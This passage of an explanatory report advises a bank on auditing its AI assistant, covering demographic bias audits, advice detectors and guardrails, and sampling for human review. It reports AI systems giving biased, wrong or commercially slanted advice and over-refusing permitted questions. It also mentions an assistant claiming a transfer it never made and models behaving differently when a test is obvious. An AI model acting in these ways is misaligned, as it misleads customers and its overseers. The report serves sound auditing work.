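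Eloundou and colleagues took the first message of real chats and had ChatGPT answer it again with different stored names. A second language model then assessed whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. For the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, ChatGPT suggested engineering projects about 95% of the time when the stored name was Anthony, but only about half the time when it was Ashley.

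Such a pair can also arise by chance. If both names got education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, a quarter of the pairs would give education to Ashley and engineering to Anthony, and another quarter would do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones, which gives 25% − 25% = 0 in this example. With the actual figures for Anthony and Ashley, the result is about 47.5% − 2.5% = 45%, if the judge rates every such pair as harmful.

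When Eloundou and colleagues told the LLM judge which reply had gone to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after they swapped the groups. They solved this by hiding the groups, and they also showed the judge each pair of replies in both orders. A bank that uses an LLM judge to compare replies should do the same.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports no difference between groups in the overall quality of replies. The judge found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases, and up to about 1% in some subject areas with older models. Stories and other long, open-ended tasks had the highest rates.

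The judge agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race and ethnicity. It also found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender. That could mean ChatGPT stereotyped less by race, but a judge that is worse at recognizing racial stereotypes would produce the same result.

The models in that study are now out of date, but OpenAI still includes a first-person fairness evaluation in the 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.6. The test's main weakness for the bank is that it counts stereotypes, and a waiver that only one of two customers hears about may not reflect one. The bank therefore also needs to compare outcomes.

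### What audits found in 2026

The clearest evidence of unequal advice comes from salary negotiation. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent models 86,000 requests on behalf of equally qualified job candidates. In 6,000 requests, the candidate stated a gender and asked an open question. The recommended salary averaged $2,408 more for men. In the other 80,000, only the candidate's first name and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915.

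The models also gave men and women different priorities. Born and colleagues had the models rank 25 things a candidate might negotiate. Remote work and parental leave ranked higher for women, and stock options and relocation help ranked higher for men. In the open questions, 80% of mentions of childcare support came in advice to women, although no candidate had mentioned children. An individual woman would probably find nothing wrong with advice to ask about flexible hours.

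In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) found much less evidence of bias. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of acute pain and 50 cases written by clinicians. Some runs stated the patient's race and sex, while others suggested them only through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The models' pain ratings were similar enough across patient groups to rule out a difference of more than one point on a ten-point scale.

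The study's evidence on opioids is weaker. In the first part, which covered four models, the results were too imprecise to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients got a strong opioid. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of replies, depending on the model and its settings.

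The same two researchers had found larger effects in emergency triage, where staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) collected 374,275 answers from five models, using cases based on real emergency records with invented names. Changing the patient's gender altered the urgency score in 9.9% of pairs with GPT-4.1-Nano and in 43.8% with Nemotron-3-Super.

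Nemotron's changes went in both directions almost equally, with men slightly more likely to get the less urgent score, although its high flip rate makes it look like the most biased of the five models. When DeepSeek-V3.1 scored the man and the woman differently, the woman got the less urgent score 2.15 times as often as the man. A hospital that chose a model by flip rate alone could reject Nemotron for being erratic and overlook DeepSeek's bias against women.

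Replies to different users can differ in tone even when they have the same substance. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, gave GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B 30 requests for career advice from users with eight stated identities, such as "a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused anyone. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", with younger men, while LLaMA's replies varied more in how positive they sounded. Both models are old, and each gave only one reply per request and identity. The replies were also short, at 120 to 150 words, so a single extra "might" raises the hedging rate by about 0.7 per 100 words. The study supports measuring tone more strongly than it supports the claim that any current assistant is biased in this way.

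### Ratings, rankings and a failed replication

These audits differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why their results conflict. Lukk (2026) proposed in *FairFund-Bench* that the form of the question partly explains the conflict. Lukk gave 14 models 600 requests for charitable aid that differed in the applicant's name and circumstances. The models favored applicants from ethnic minorities when rating one request at a time, but placed some of the same groups lower when ranking several requests side by side.

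Lukk also found that models behave differently when a test is obvious. When asked to divide $10,000 among identical requests with different names, they mostly split it equally, and the average gap between racial groups was $36. The gap was $121 when the requests also differed in content, which made the purpose of the test less obvious.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the difference between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They preregistered the main test, then sent 40,726 requests to five current models, asking for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes/no decision or a ranking of four applications. This gave 36 planned comparisons, from three fields, four groups and three kinds of question. None remained significant after correction, and the direction of the results didn't reverse between rating and ranking.

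A null result is only informative if the study could have found an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities to some of the rankings. Their method measured a disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Lukk's largest ranking effect was 0.067 positions. After collecting more data on hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty that large for Black applicants there, but not in lending, the field closest to the bank's.

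Their results are also consistent with a small effect in ratings. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half the difference Lukk found for aid. The difference was in the same direction in four of the five models, but it was not statistically significant after correction.

Another reason to read the replication narrowly is that Vohra and Ravikiran let models give applications equal ranks, whereas Lukk asked for an order. Their models gave equal ranks every time the applications differed only in the name, but they did the same when the only difference was a hobby. So the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference, but they don't rule one out either, since a model that has to put one applicant first might still choose by name. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original requests on their five models, the effects were in the same direction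 as Lukk's but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Applicants at the top of the list gained 0.11 positions on average, an effect comparable to or larger than any demographic difference in the rankings. Order can matter far more in other systems. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested models that choose from a fixed list of answers, which companies use to route requests or approve actions. Swapping two of the options changed between 0% and 72.6% of the choices, depending on the model. If a test always lists one group first, a preference for the first option can look like a preference for that group.

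Vohra and Ravikiran also made a mistake the bank could easily repeat. In a side test of different instructions, their software happened to pair Black names with weaker applications, and the models appeared to rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. Before interpreting any gap, the bank should check that both groups of names appeared on the same requests.

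### Names, model versions and many comparisons

Audits that use only names may miss some bias, because a name is a weak signal of who someone is. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. They indicated race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations, or an explicit label such as "User is a Black male".

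For each prompt, they measured how adding the signal changed the answer. The changes were almost identical for Black and White users when the kind of signal was the same, with an average correlation of 0.98, but the correlation fell to 0.66 when they used different kinds of signal for the same group. The kind of signal therefore affected the answers more than the race it was meant to indicate. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the racial gap depended on the signal.

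Tests that used names or past conversations to signal race found little or no average difference between the races, while tests that used dialect or explicit labels often found one. A bank that tested only names might therefore conclude that its assistant treats everyone equally, even though customers who write in a particular dialect get worse answers. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found this problem in Amazon's customer-service assistant, Rufus, which was more likely to give low-quality answers to prompts in minoritized English dialects. Typos made the problem worse. The bank should therefore include requests in dialects and in imperfect English. These would also help with the borderline case in its policy, in which a customer writes in broken English and hears only about the basic account.

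Bias also varies with the model version. Gao and colleagues had 14 models decide whether to call back job applicants, using 24,024 pairs for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. The other 13 models, from 2024 or later, either showed no significant gap or favored Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but their evidence for the older generation comes from a single model. The variation among the newer models is better established. An old audit is poor evidence about a new model, so the bank should repeat its tests after every update.

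Comparing models by their bias scores is difficult even when they are all current. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias tests to ten leading models. The tests could detect bias, but they generally ranked the models differently. Agreement between the rankings was better than chance only for age bias, and that result did not hold up under further checks. A vendor's claim that its model is the least biased may therefore be true on one test but not on most others.

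Large audits make many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. At the usual 5% level, 36 tests of unbiased models would produce about two false findings on average, and 1,386 tests would produce about 69. A Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, so each result needed a p-value below 0.0036, and the results for two models that had seemed to favor Black applicants were no longer significant. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results reported as significant.

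The bank's p-value of about 0.0016 is convincing if it tested only fee waivers. If it had tested five decisions for each of eight groups, the Bonferroni threshold for those 40 comparisons would be 0.00125, and the waiver gap would no longer count as significant. The bank should choose a few important comparisons in advance and treat anything else it notices as a reason for a new test.

Multiple comparisons can't explain the salary results, because Born and colleagues found gaps in the same direction in all four models, with p-values below 0.001. The findings more likely conflict because the audits gave the models different amounts of information. Born and colleagues deliberately included few details in their open questions, so the models had to infer what the candidate wanted. The hiring, lending and pain audits supplied a full profile or medical case and asked for a narrow answer. No audit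 has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests the bank should pay particular attention to open questions such as "What should I do with my savings?"

### When different treatment is legitimate

A difference between replies is not always bias. At the bank, a 17-year-old can't open an account that requires customers to be 18. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases from the paired comparisons in their triage audit because the condition was linked to the patient's sex. Tonneau and colleagues used only questions whose correct answer didn't depend on race or gender, so they could treat any difference between groups as bias.

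It is less clear whether other differences are biased. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's stories more often had a female main character when the user had a female-sounding name, which some users might welcome and others might not. Abeliuk and colleagues note that a detail can be relevant to the request and also signal social status. If a customer mentions being a vice president at a consulting firm, the assistant could reasonably suggest an account for high earners, but it shouldn't explain the fees more carefully than it would to a cleaner.

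Bias is easier to detect when the bank separates what customers say they want from what the assistant assumes about them. Advice about saving for parental leave is useful to a customer who says she plans to take it, but if the assistant raises the subject only because her name is Emily, it is guessing from a stereotype. For each decision it tests, the bank can list the facts that are allowed to affect the outcome, such as age for the account or a previous waiver for the fee. The test then keeps those facts the same and changes only facts not on the list.

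A counterfactual test can't show whether the listed facts are themselves fair. Suppose the assistant waives fees only for customers with more than 5,000 in savings. Changing the name will make no difference, yet groups with lower average savings will get fewer waivers. An assistant that steers every customer toward the bank's own fund would also pass, because it gives everyone the same bad advice.

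### Testing a live assistant without storing protected attributes

To compare real outcomes between groups, the bank would need to know each customer's ethnicity, religion or other protected attributes. Storing these would add some of the most sensitive kinds of personal data to its logs. Guessing them from names would create much the same data, with many errors.

A counterfactual test avoids this because the attributes belong to invented customers. The bank could adapt a method from OpenAI's study. It would take a random sample of real first messages, remove the personal data and insert names from a prepared list. It would then send the messages to a copy of the assistant connected to invented accounts, so that no test could trigger a real refund. A program or an LLM judge would record the outcomes, and staff would see only the totals.

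The detectors that remove personal data make mistakes, so the bank should restrict access to the cleaned messages and delete them after the test. A message may also contain clues about the original customer, such as "my wife and I" or the name of a church, that could contradict the new name. A reviewer could remove such messages from a small sample, but the remaining ones would be less representative.

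Using only the first message also leaves later replies untested. The bank can't simply replay the rest of a real conversation with a new name, because the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply. A language model could play the customer, but some of the difference between two conversations might then come from the simulated customer, unless it behaved the same way whatever the name.

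Detecting a small gap requires a large sample. If about 4.5% of pairs differ, as in the waiver example, 2,000 pairs give the bank a good chance of detecting a gap of 1.5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.5 points, it would need about 14,000 pairs. At five seconds per reply, generating those 28,000 replies would take about 39 hours one at a time, and much less if the bank ran many at once.

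If the test finds a gap, the bank can sometimes remove the cause by withholding the attribute. In the triage audit, removing the patient's name, age and gender cut Gemini-3-Flash's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as the 0.4% when nothing changed. The bank's assistant probably doesn't need a customer's name to decide on a fee waiver. But it may still pick up clues from other data. When Young and Matthews removed the name and gender but kept the age, DeepSeek still gave women the less urgent score 1.25 times as often as men. So after removing names, the bank should repeat the test with pairs of customers who differ in the remaining clues, such as their dialect or the payments on their accounts.

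## How can inappropriate advice and recommendations be detected?

An assistant that treats every customer alike can still give them all bad advice. A detector can recognize a card number by its form, but bad advice has no particular form, and the reply often doesn't contain enough information to judge it. Suppose the bank lets its assistant recommend savings accounts and cards, but not investments. Its advice can then go wrong in four ways:

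| Failure | Example reply | Why it breaks the policy | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice the assistant may not give | "Move your savings into our share fund" | The bank forbids investment advice | The reply and the question it answers |
| Wrong advice | "You can close your fixed-term account early for free" | The account charges a fee | The account's current terms |
| Advice unsuited to this customer | "Put the 20,000 in our five-year account, which pays the most" | She needs the money for a house in March | Her earlier messages or her record |
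| Advice that serves an undisclosed interest | "Our travel card is the best one for you" | The bank told the assistant to promote that card, and a cheaper one would suit her as well | The assistant's instructions and many other replies |

A more capable detector wouldn't remove the need for this evidence. Nothing in the words "for free" reveals whether the account charges a fee. (Advice that differs by demographic group is a separate problem, which only paired tests reveal.)

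### The line between information and advice

The share-fund reply breaks the policy because it is advice, no matter how good the fund is. A detector has to distinguish such advice from information about the same product. For example, "The share fund charges 0.4% a year and can lose value" uses similar vocabulary but contains no recommendation.

IBM built a detector for health advice, which *Backprompting* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2025) defines as text that explicitly recommends or suggests a course of action. The detector does not distinguish helpful advice from harmful advice.

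Training such a detector requires examples, but before launch a company has no real replies from its assistant, and texts that people write differ from those that language models write. Cheng and colleagues therefore made synthetic replies from existing texts:

1. Take a text from a public dataset, such as a sentence of health advice.
2. Ask a language model which question the text could answer.
3. Put that question to the model and keep its reply, which resembles what a deployed assistant would write.
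4. Sort the replies with an earlier classifier, then group similar ones into clusters.
5. Have a person label the reply at the center of each cluster, and give the same label to the rest of the cluster.

Cheng and colleagues checked the labels by reading two random replies from each cluster. Between 87.5% and 100% of the labels were correct, depending on the dataset. Most errors were health texts that the method had labeled as advice although they contained no explicit recommendation. The researchers also trained the detector on replies unrelated to health, because most text a deployed guardrail processes is irrelevant to its task.

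They then tested it on HeAL, a benchmark for recognizing health advice:

| | IBM's detector | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85.1% | 93.4% |
| Precision | 89.9% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy | 85.3% | 81.6% |
| False-positive rate | 14% | 36% |

The false-positive rates follow from the other figures, which are consistent with a test set of 402 texts, 241 of them containing advice. GPT-4o, an older model, missed less advice but wrongly flagged more than a third of the acceptable texts. IBM has deployed its detector in an internal suite of guardrails, and Cheng and colleagues suggest using the same method to detect legal and financial advice.

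*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google assistant that interviews patients and leaves the diagnosis and treatment to a doctor, who reviews the case afterward. g-AMIE must not give individualized medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. "People with a fever should drink plenty of water" is advice under IBM's definition but probably not under Google's.

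The bank's policy is closer to Google's because it forbids presenting an investment as a good choice for a particular customer. A detector trained on IBM's definition would also flag general guidance, such as "Savers should keep some money where they can reach it quickly", which the bank may want to allow.

Vedadi and colleagues instructed g-AMIE not to give advice and added a second component, the guardrail agent, which screens every reply before the patient sees it. Worried patients ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may provide one. The agent's prompt contains the definition of advice and numerous examples, and the researchers refined it using earlier conversations that medical students had labeled. If the agent finds advice, it rewrites the reply, with a limit of three rewrites to keep the patient from waiting too long.

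In the test, actors played patients in 60 scenarios and were told to ask questions, including about their diagnosis. Physicians then rated the transcripts. g-AMIE avoided individualized advice in 90.0% of consultations. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, working under the same restriction, did so in 91.7%, and early-career physicians in 71.7%.

Advice therefore got through in 6 of g-AMIE's 60 consultations. With so few consultations, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 20%. The figure also covers the whole system, so it isn't the guardrail agent's miss rate. To measure what a similar guardrail contributes, the bank would have to keep the assistant's original drafts and count how many contained advice before the guardrail rewrote them. If that number rose, the bank would know the assistant had changed, even if customers saw no difference.

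### What ready-made guardrails catch

A bank that buys a guardrail can't assume it covers financial advice. *Poly-Guard* tested 19 guardrails in eight domains. In finance, recall ranged from 0% for Azure Content Safety to 86.0% for the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian. In law, recall ranged from 0% to 86.6%, with Llama Guard 2 scoring highest.

Llama Guard 2's top detection rate in law is misleading because it also appears to have flagged about nine in ten acceptable cases. This estimate follows from its detection rate and its F1 of only 0.62 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and acceptable cases. Granite Guardian caught fewer harmful cases (74.3%) but wrongly flagged only about 11% of acceptable ones.

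Recall also varied widely between categories. On rules from the District of Columbia Bar, a professional body for lawyers, the guardrail model WildGuard caught 93.3% of the harmful cases in one category and 33.8% in another, each with about 60 cases.

A more serious problem for the bank is that the finance test covers deliberate misuse, such as insider trading and money laundering. The software that extracted the benchmark's rules from financial regulations was instructed to skip routine duties, such as suitability disclosures. A recall of 86% therefore does not show whether the guardrail would detect a five-year account being offered to someone who needs the money in March.

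### Whether advice suits the customer

The closest test of suitability comes from medicine. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (November 2026) presents a guardrail that assesses medical replies separately for safety, compliance and ethics. Safety concerns harm to the patient, and compliance includes whether the assistant has exceeded its authorized role. A correct prescription from an assistant that isn't allowed to prescribe is safe but not compliant. The bank needs to make these assessments separately too, because its assistant could give sound advice that it isn't allowed to give.

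Two of the benchmark's tasks test whether a drug suits a particular patient. The cases come in pairs that describe the same patient but propose different drugs. In one task, the unsafe drug interacts with something the patient already takes, and in the other it conflicts with the patient's condition. The table shows F1 scores for a general model from Anthropic, an older guardrail from Meta and the largest version of MedGuard.

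| F1 | MedGuard | Claude Fable 5 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medical safety | 92.8% | 87.6% | 53.5% |
| Medical compliance | 92.6% | 88.2% | 62.6% |
| Drug interactions | 59.1% | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| Conflicts with the patient's condition | 63.1% | 66.7% | 49.7% |

On the two drug tasks, no model in the comparison had a higher F1 than a detector that simply flagged every drug, assuming the benchmark calculates F1 on the unsafe cases, as is usual. Half the cases are unsafe, so such a detector would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 67%.

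The models more likely scored low because they lacked enough information about the drugs or failed to apply it to the patient than because the labels were wrong. Physicians reviewed 500 random safety cases and found 98.6% of the labels correct, although that sample also included easier tasks.

The bank should have an easier problem, because it sells perhaps a few dozen products and knows the terms of each. It can write rules for the clearest conflicts between a product and a customer's circumstances. One rule could flag a recommendation for a fixed-term account if the customer has said she needs the money before the term ends, and another could flag a recommendation for a new credit card if the customer is behind on payments. An LLM judge with access to the customer's record and the product's terms could assess the other recommendations.

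The bank will still be unable to assess some recommendations, for example because it can't see a customer's debts elsewhere. MedGuard labels a reply unsafe if missing information leaves a serious safety concern unresolved. That is sensible for a guardrail, but in a metric it would combine advice known to be bad with advice nobody could judge, so the bank should count "not enough information" separately.

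Advice can also be unsuitable without containing a false statement. A reply can describe the five-year account accurately but leave out that the customer can't withdraw early. One of MedGuard's models was trained to mark the place where a missing warning belongs, such as between the third and fourth sentences. The bank's reviewers could mark omissions the same way, so that two people who notice the same missing warning record the same span.

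### Checking replies against the firm's own terms

Wrong statements about the bank's products are easier to catch, because the bank has the correct terms. Three kinds of rule are useful here:

- **Approved offers.** Every product, rate and fee in a reply must match the current product table, and the offer must be open to this customer.
- **Price and refund limits.** A refund must not exceed the fee the customer paid or the assistant's own limit. The rule should cover the reply as well as the tool call, because "I'll refund you 80" is a promise even if no refund follows.
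- **Required referrals.** Some subjects, such as missed mortgage payments or suspected fraud, must go to a person. The rule should look for the transfer in the log, because an assistant can write "I'm transferring you now" without doing it.

Product names and amounts are easy to match. Conditions are harder, because "free", "no charge" and "you won't lose anything" can all mean the same thing. A language model can convert each claim into a standard form, such as "early closure fee: none", and a rule can then compare it with the terms. The comparison is reliable, but the model may overlook or misread a claim.

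A check like this could have caught the error that led to a legal case. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. But the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

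In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and found no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

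The chatbot said customers could apply for the refund after travel, but the airline's page in effect said they could not. With these claims in a standard form, "apply after travel: yes" and "apply after travel: no", a rule could have flagged the mismatch. A detector for forbidden advice would probably have missed it, since the chatbot was meant to explain the refund procedure. A rule requiring a link to the official terms would have passed the reply, because it included one.

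Such a check needs a reliable reference. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the source of the mistake is unknown. If the wording came from an outdated document, comparing the reply with that document would not have revealed the mistake. The bank should therefore keep a set of terms marked with their date, separate from the documents the assistant reads. The staff who run each product should be responsible for updating it.

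Assistants make similar mistakes with public information. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a study of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections in November. According to a summary of the story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the mistakes were serious enough that someone relying on them might, for example, miss a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

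In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A reviewer would need the official calendar to notice the error, because a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one. NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots, and four of them produced lists of candidates to vote for, a failure that a reviewer could recognize from the reply alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface, though the nonprofit behind the study got comparable results on Claude's website.

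### Recommendations that serve the company

Advice can be permitted, accurate and suitable, and still favor a product because that product earns the company more. A reviewer can't detect this from one reply, because the recommended product may also be the best one for that customer.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, audited the shopping advice of popular chatbots in September. They took 117 product questions written by real users and sent each one three times to ChatGPT and to Google's Gemini, through both the public website and the developer interface. They also entered the questions into Google Search, which sometimes answers with an AI Overview. In total they collected 1,536 responses. Of the 836 from the public versions, 700 recommended at least one product or brand, and the table describes those.

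| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Average overlap between repeated answers | 18% | 29% | 42% |

The overlap is the number of products that appear in both answers, divided by the number that appear in either. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

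A list of phrases can easily detect first-person preferences, such as "my pick would be". In a reply about investments, such a phrase would be a strong sign that the bank's assistant had moved from giving information to giving advice. But a rule based only on these phrases would have missed 93% of the Gemini responses that recommended products. Many of those responses called a product the best without using the first person.

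Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise the concern of undisclosed interests because OpenAI and Google earn money from advertising. But they measured how the chatbots presented products, not whether advertisers influenced the choice, so none of these figures is evidence of such an interest. A chatbot could recommend a phone in the first person without commercial bias, and a neutral-looking list could still leave out the cheapest phone.

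The bank could check for such influence with a counterfactual test that changes only the incentive. It would set up two copies of its assistant, only one of them instructed to promote the travel card, and send both the same requests from invented customers for whom a cheaper card is just as good. If the copy with the instruction recommends the travel card far more often, the instruction is influencing the advice. An assistant without such an instruction may still favor one card because of marketing pages. The bank could test for that by swapping the two cards' names throughout the documents while leaving the fees and features in place.

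The test needs many repetitions because ChatGPT's answers to the same question had so few products in common. It should also run on the public version of the assistant where possible, because ChatGPT's website and developer interface had, on average, only 12.0% of their displayed source websites in common for identical questions sent less than a second apart.

The bank may have good commercial reasons to promote its own card. In that case, it can enforce disclosure with a rule that any reply recommending a promoted product must include an approved sentence about the bank's interest.

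### The cost of too much caution

A metric that counted only violations would give a perfect score to an assistant that refused every question about money. Suppose 200 of the bank's 40,000 monthly conversations about investments contain forbidden advice. If the bank blocked every reply flagged by a detector with the same error rates as IBM's, it would stop about 170 of the 200 violations. It would also block about 5,700 acceptable replies, or about 33 for each violation stopped. The bank's conversations may be easier to classify than IBM's test set, but even a false-positive rate of 2% would block about 800 acceptable replies.

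Adding warnings as a precaution can change what people do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied this in an experiment covering 11,666 visits to a large public hospital in China. They offered a random half of the patients a health chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot added a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without any caution in 94.5% of mentions.

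The patients' treatment shifted in the same direction. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and increased the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. Chen and colleagues estimate that, among patients who used it, the chatbot cut the chance of a prescription by 27 points.

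They attribute the chatbot's uneven caution to developers' fear of liability. Developers might be blamed for a harmful drug, but patients and the health system pay for unnecessary tests. Whether patients were better or worse off is unclear. Overprescription is common in China, so some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary.

The bank's assistant could steer customers in a similar way. If it warns about losses whenever it discusses the share fund, but never mentions that inflation reduces the value of savings, it may push customers toward savings accounts without breaking any rule about advice. The bank could check for this by counting how often the assistant gives a warning with each product and comparing those counts with what its policy requires.

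The question bank also needs to measure how often the assistant fails to answer questions it is allowed to answer. These questions should closely resemble forbidden ones, because those are the ones the assistant is most likely to refuse by mistake. *Poly-Guard* creates its acceptable cases by making minimal changes to harmful ones. The question bank could pair "Should I put my savings in the share fund?" with "If I put my savings in the share fund, what will it charge me?" The assistant passes the pair only if it declines to recommend the fund in the first case and states the charge in the second. An assistant that refuses everything would handle half the questions correctly but pass none of the pairs.

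Searching for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss some unhelpful replies. The reply "Charges vary, so please see our website" contains no refusal, but the customer still doesn't know the charge. Reviewers should check whether the customer received the information the policy allows.

A refusal also harms the customer less if the assistant passes the case to someone qualified to give the advice. g-AMIE withheld its advice but took a more complete medical history than either group of clinicians, and a doctor then reviewed the case. The bank's assistant could likewise collect the facts a human adviser needs and book a call, and the bank could check its records to see whether the call took place.

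## Which conversations should people review, and how reliable are their labels?

Detectors for leaks, bias and bad advice need people to check them, but reviewers can read only a small share of the bank's 1,000,000 monthly conversations. What the bank can learn from their labels depends on how it chooses the conversations they read.

| How the bank chooses | What it can estimate | What it can't estimate |
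|---|---|---|
| At random from all conversations | The violation rate and the detector's recall | Anything very rare, unless the sample is huge |
| At random from the flags | Precision | How many violations the detector missed |
| At random within risk groups, reading more from the risky ones | The rate in each group and, after weighting, overall | The rate in any group it leaves out |
| From complaints | A minimum number of violations | The violation rate |

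### How large a random sample has to be

If the violation rate is *v*, the chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains no violation is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. At the bank's rate of 0.1%, reviewers who read a random sample of 1,000 conversations from a month with 1,000 violations have a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of seeing none of them.

When a sample of *n* conversations contains no violations, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the violation rate. The 95% limit is the rate *v* at which a sample would contain no violations only 5% of the time, so (1 − *v*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *v* ≈ 3/*n* when *v* is small. If the bank finds no violations in 3,000 conversations, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

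| Conversations read | Hours, at two minutes each | Violations expected at a rate of 0.1% | Chance of finding none | Upper limit if none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 1 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 100 | 3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 333 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.03% |

When reviewers find only a few violations, the estimated rate is still imprecise. If they find 10 in 10,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the bank probably wouldn't notice if violations rose by half. The rate of severe violations is even harder to measure. If there are 20 level 3 violations a month, the rate is 0.002%, and to show that it was no higher than that, the bank would have to review 150,000 conversations and find no level 3 violations.

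### What flags, risk groups and complaints add

Reading flags takes much less time. The detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises 10,940 flags a month, of which 950 are real violations. A random sample of 500 flags would take about 17 hours to read and contain about 43 violations, which would give an estimated precision between about 6% and 11%. But reviewers couldn't tell from those flags whether the detector had missed 50 violations or 5,000.

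Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, measured both precision and recall on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. They read 1,000 posts that the network's moderation service had labeled as harmful and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They also read 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones, of which the service had labeled only 6. Its recall was therefore 22%, though with so few harmful posts the true figure could plausibly be from 10% to 40%. Harmful posts were 27 times as common in that sample as violations are at the bank, so the bank would have to read about 27,000 conversations to find 27 violations.

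The 83.7% also needs careful interpretation, because Singh and colleagues drew about 111 posts for each of nine labels, regardless of how often the service applies each one. Precision was 100% for pornography and 51% for rudeness, but the service applies the pornography label more than 30 times as often as the rudeness label. Weighting each label by its use would give an overall precision of about 95%.

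The bank could also divide its traffic into risk groups and sample randomly from each. Of its 40,000 monthly conversations about investments, 200 contain forbidden advice, so reviewers who read 1,000 of them would find about five violations instead of one. Dobi and colleagues use a related design at Pinterest. They are more likely to select riskier content, but they always know the chance of selection, so they can still calculate an unbiased overall rate.

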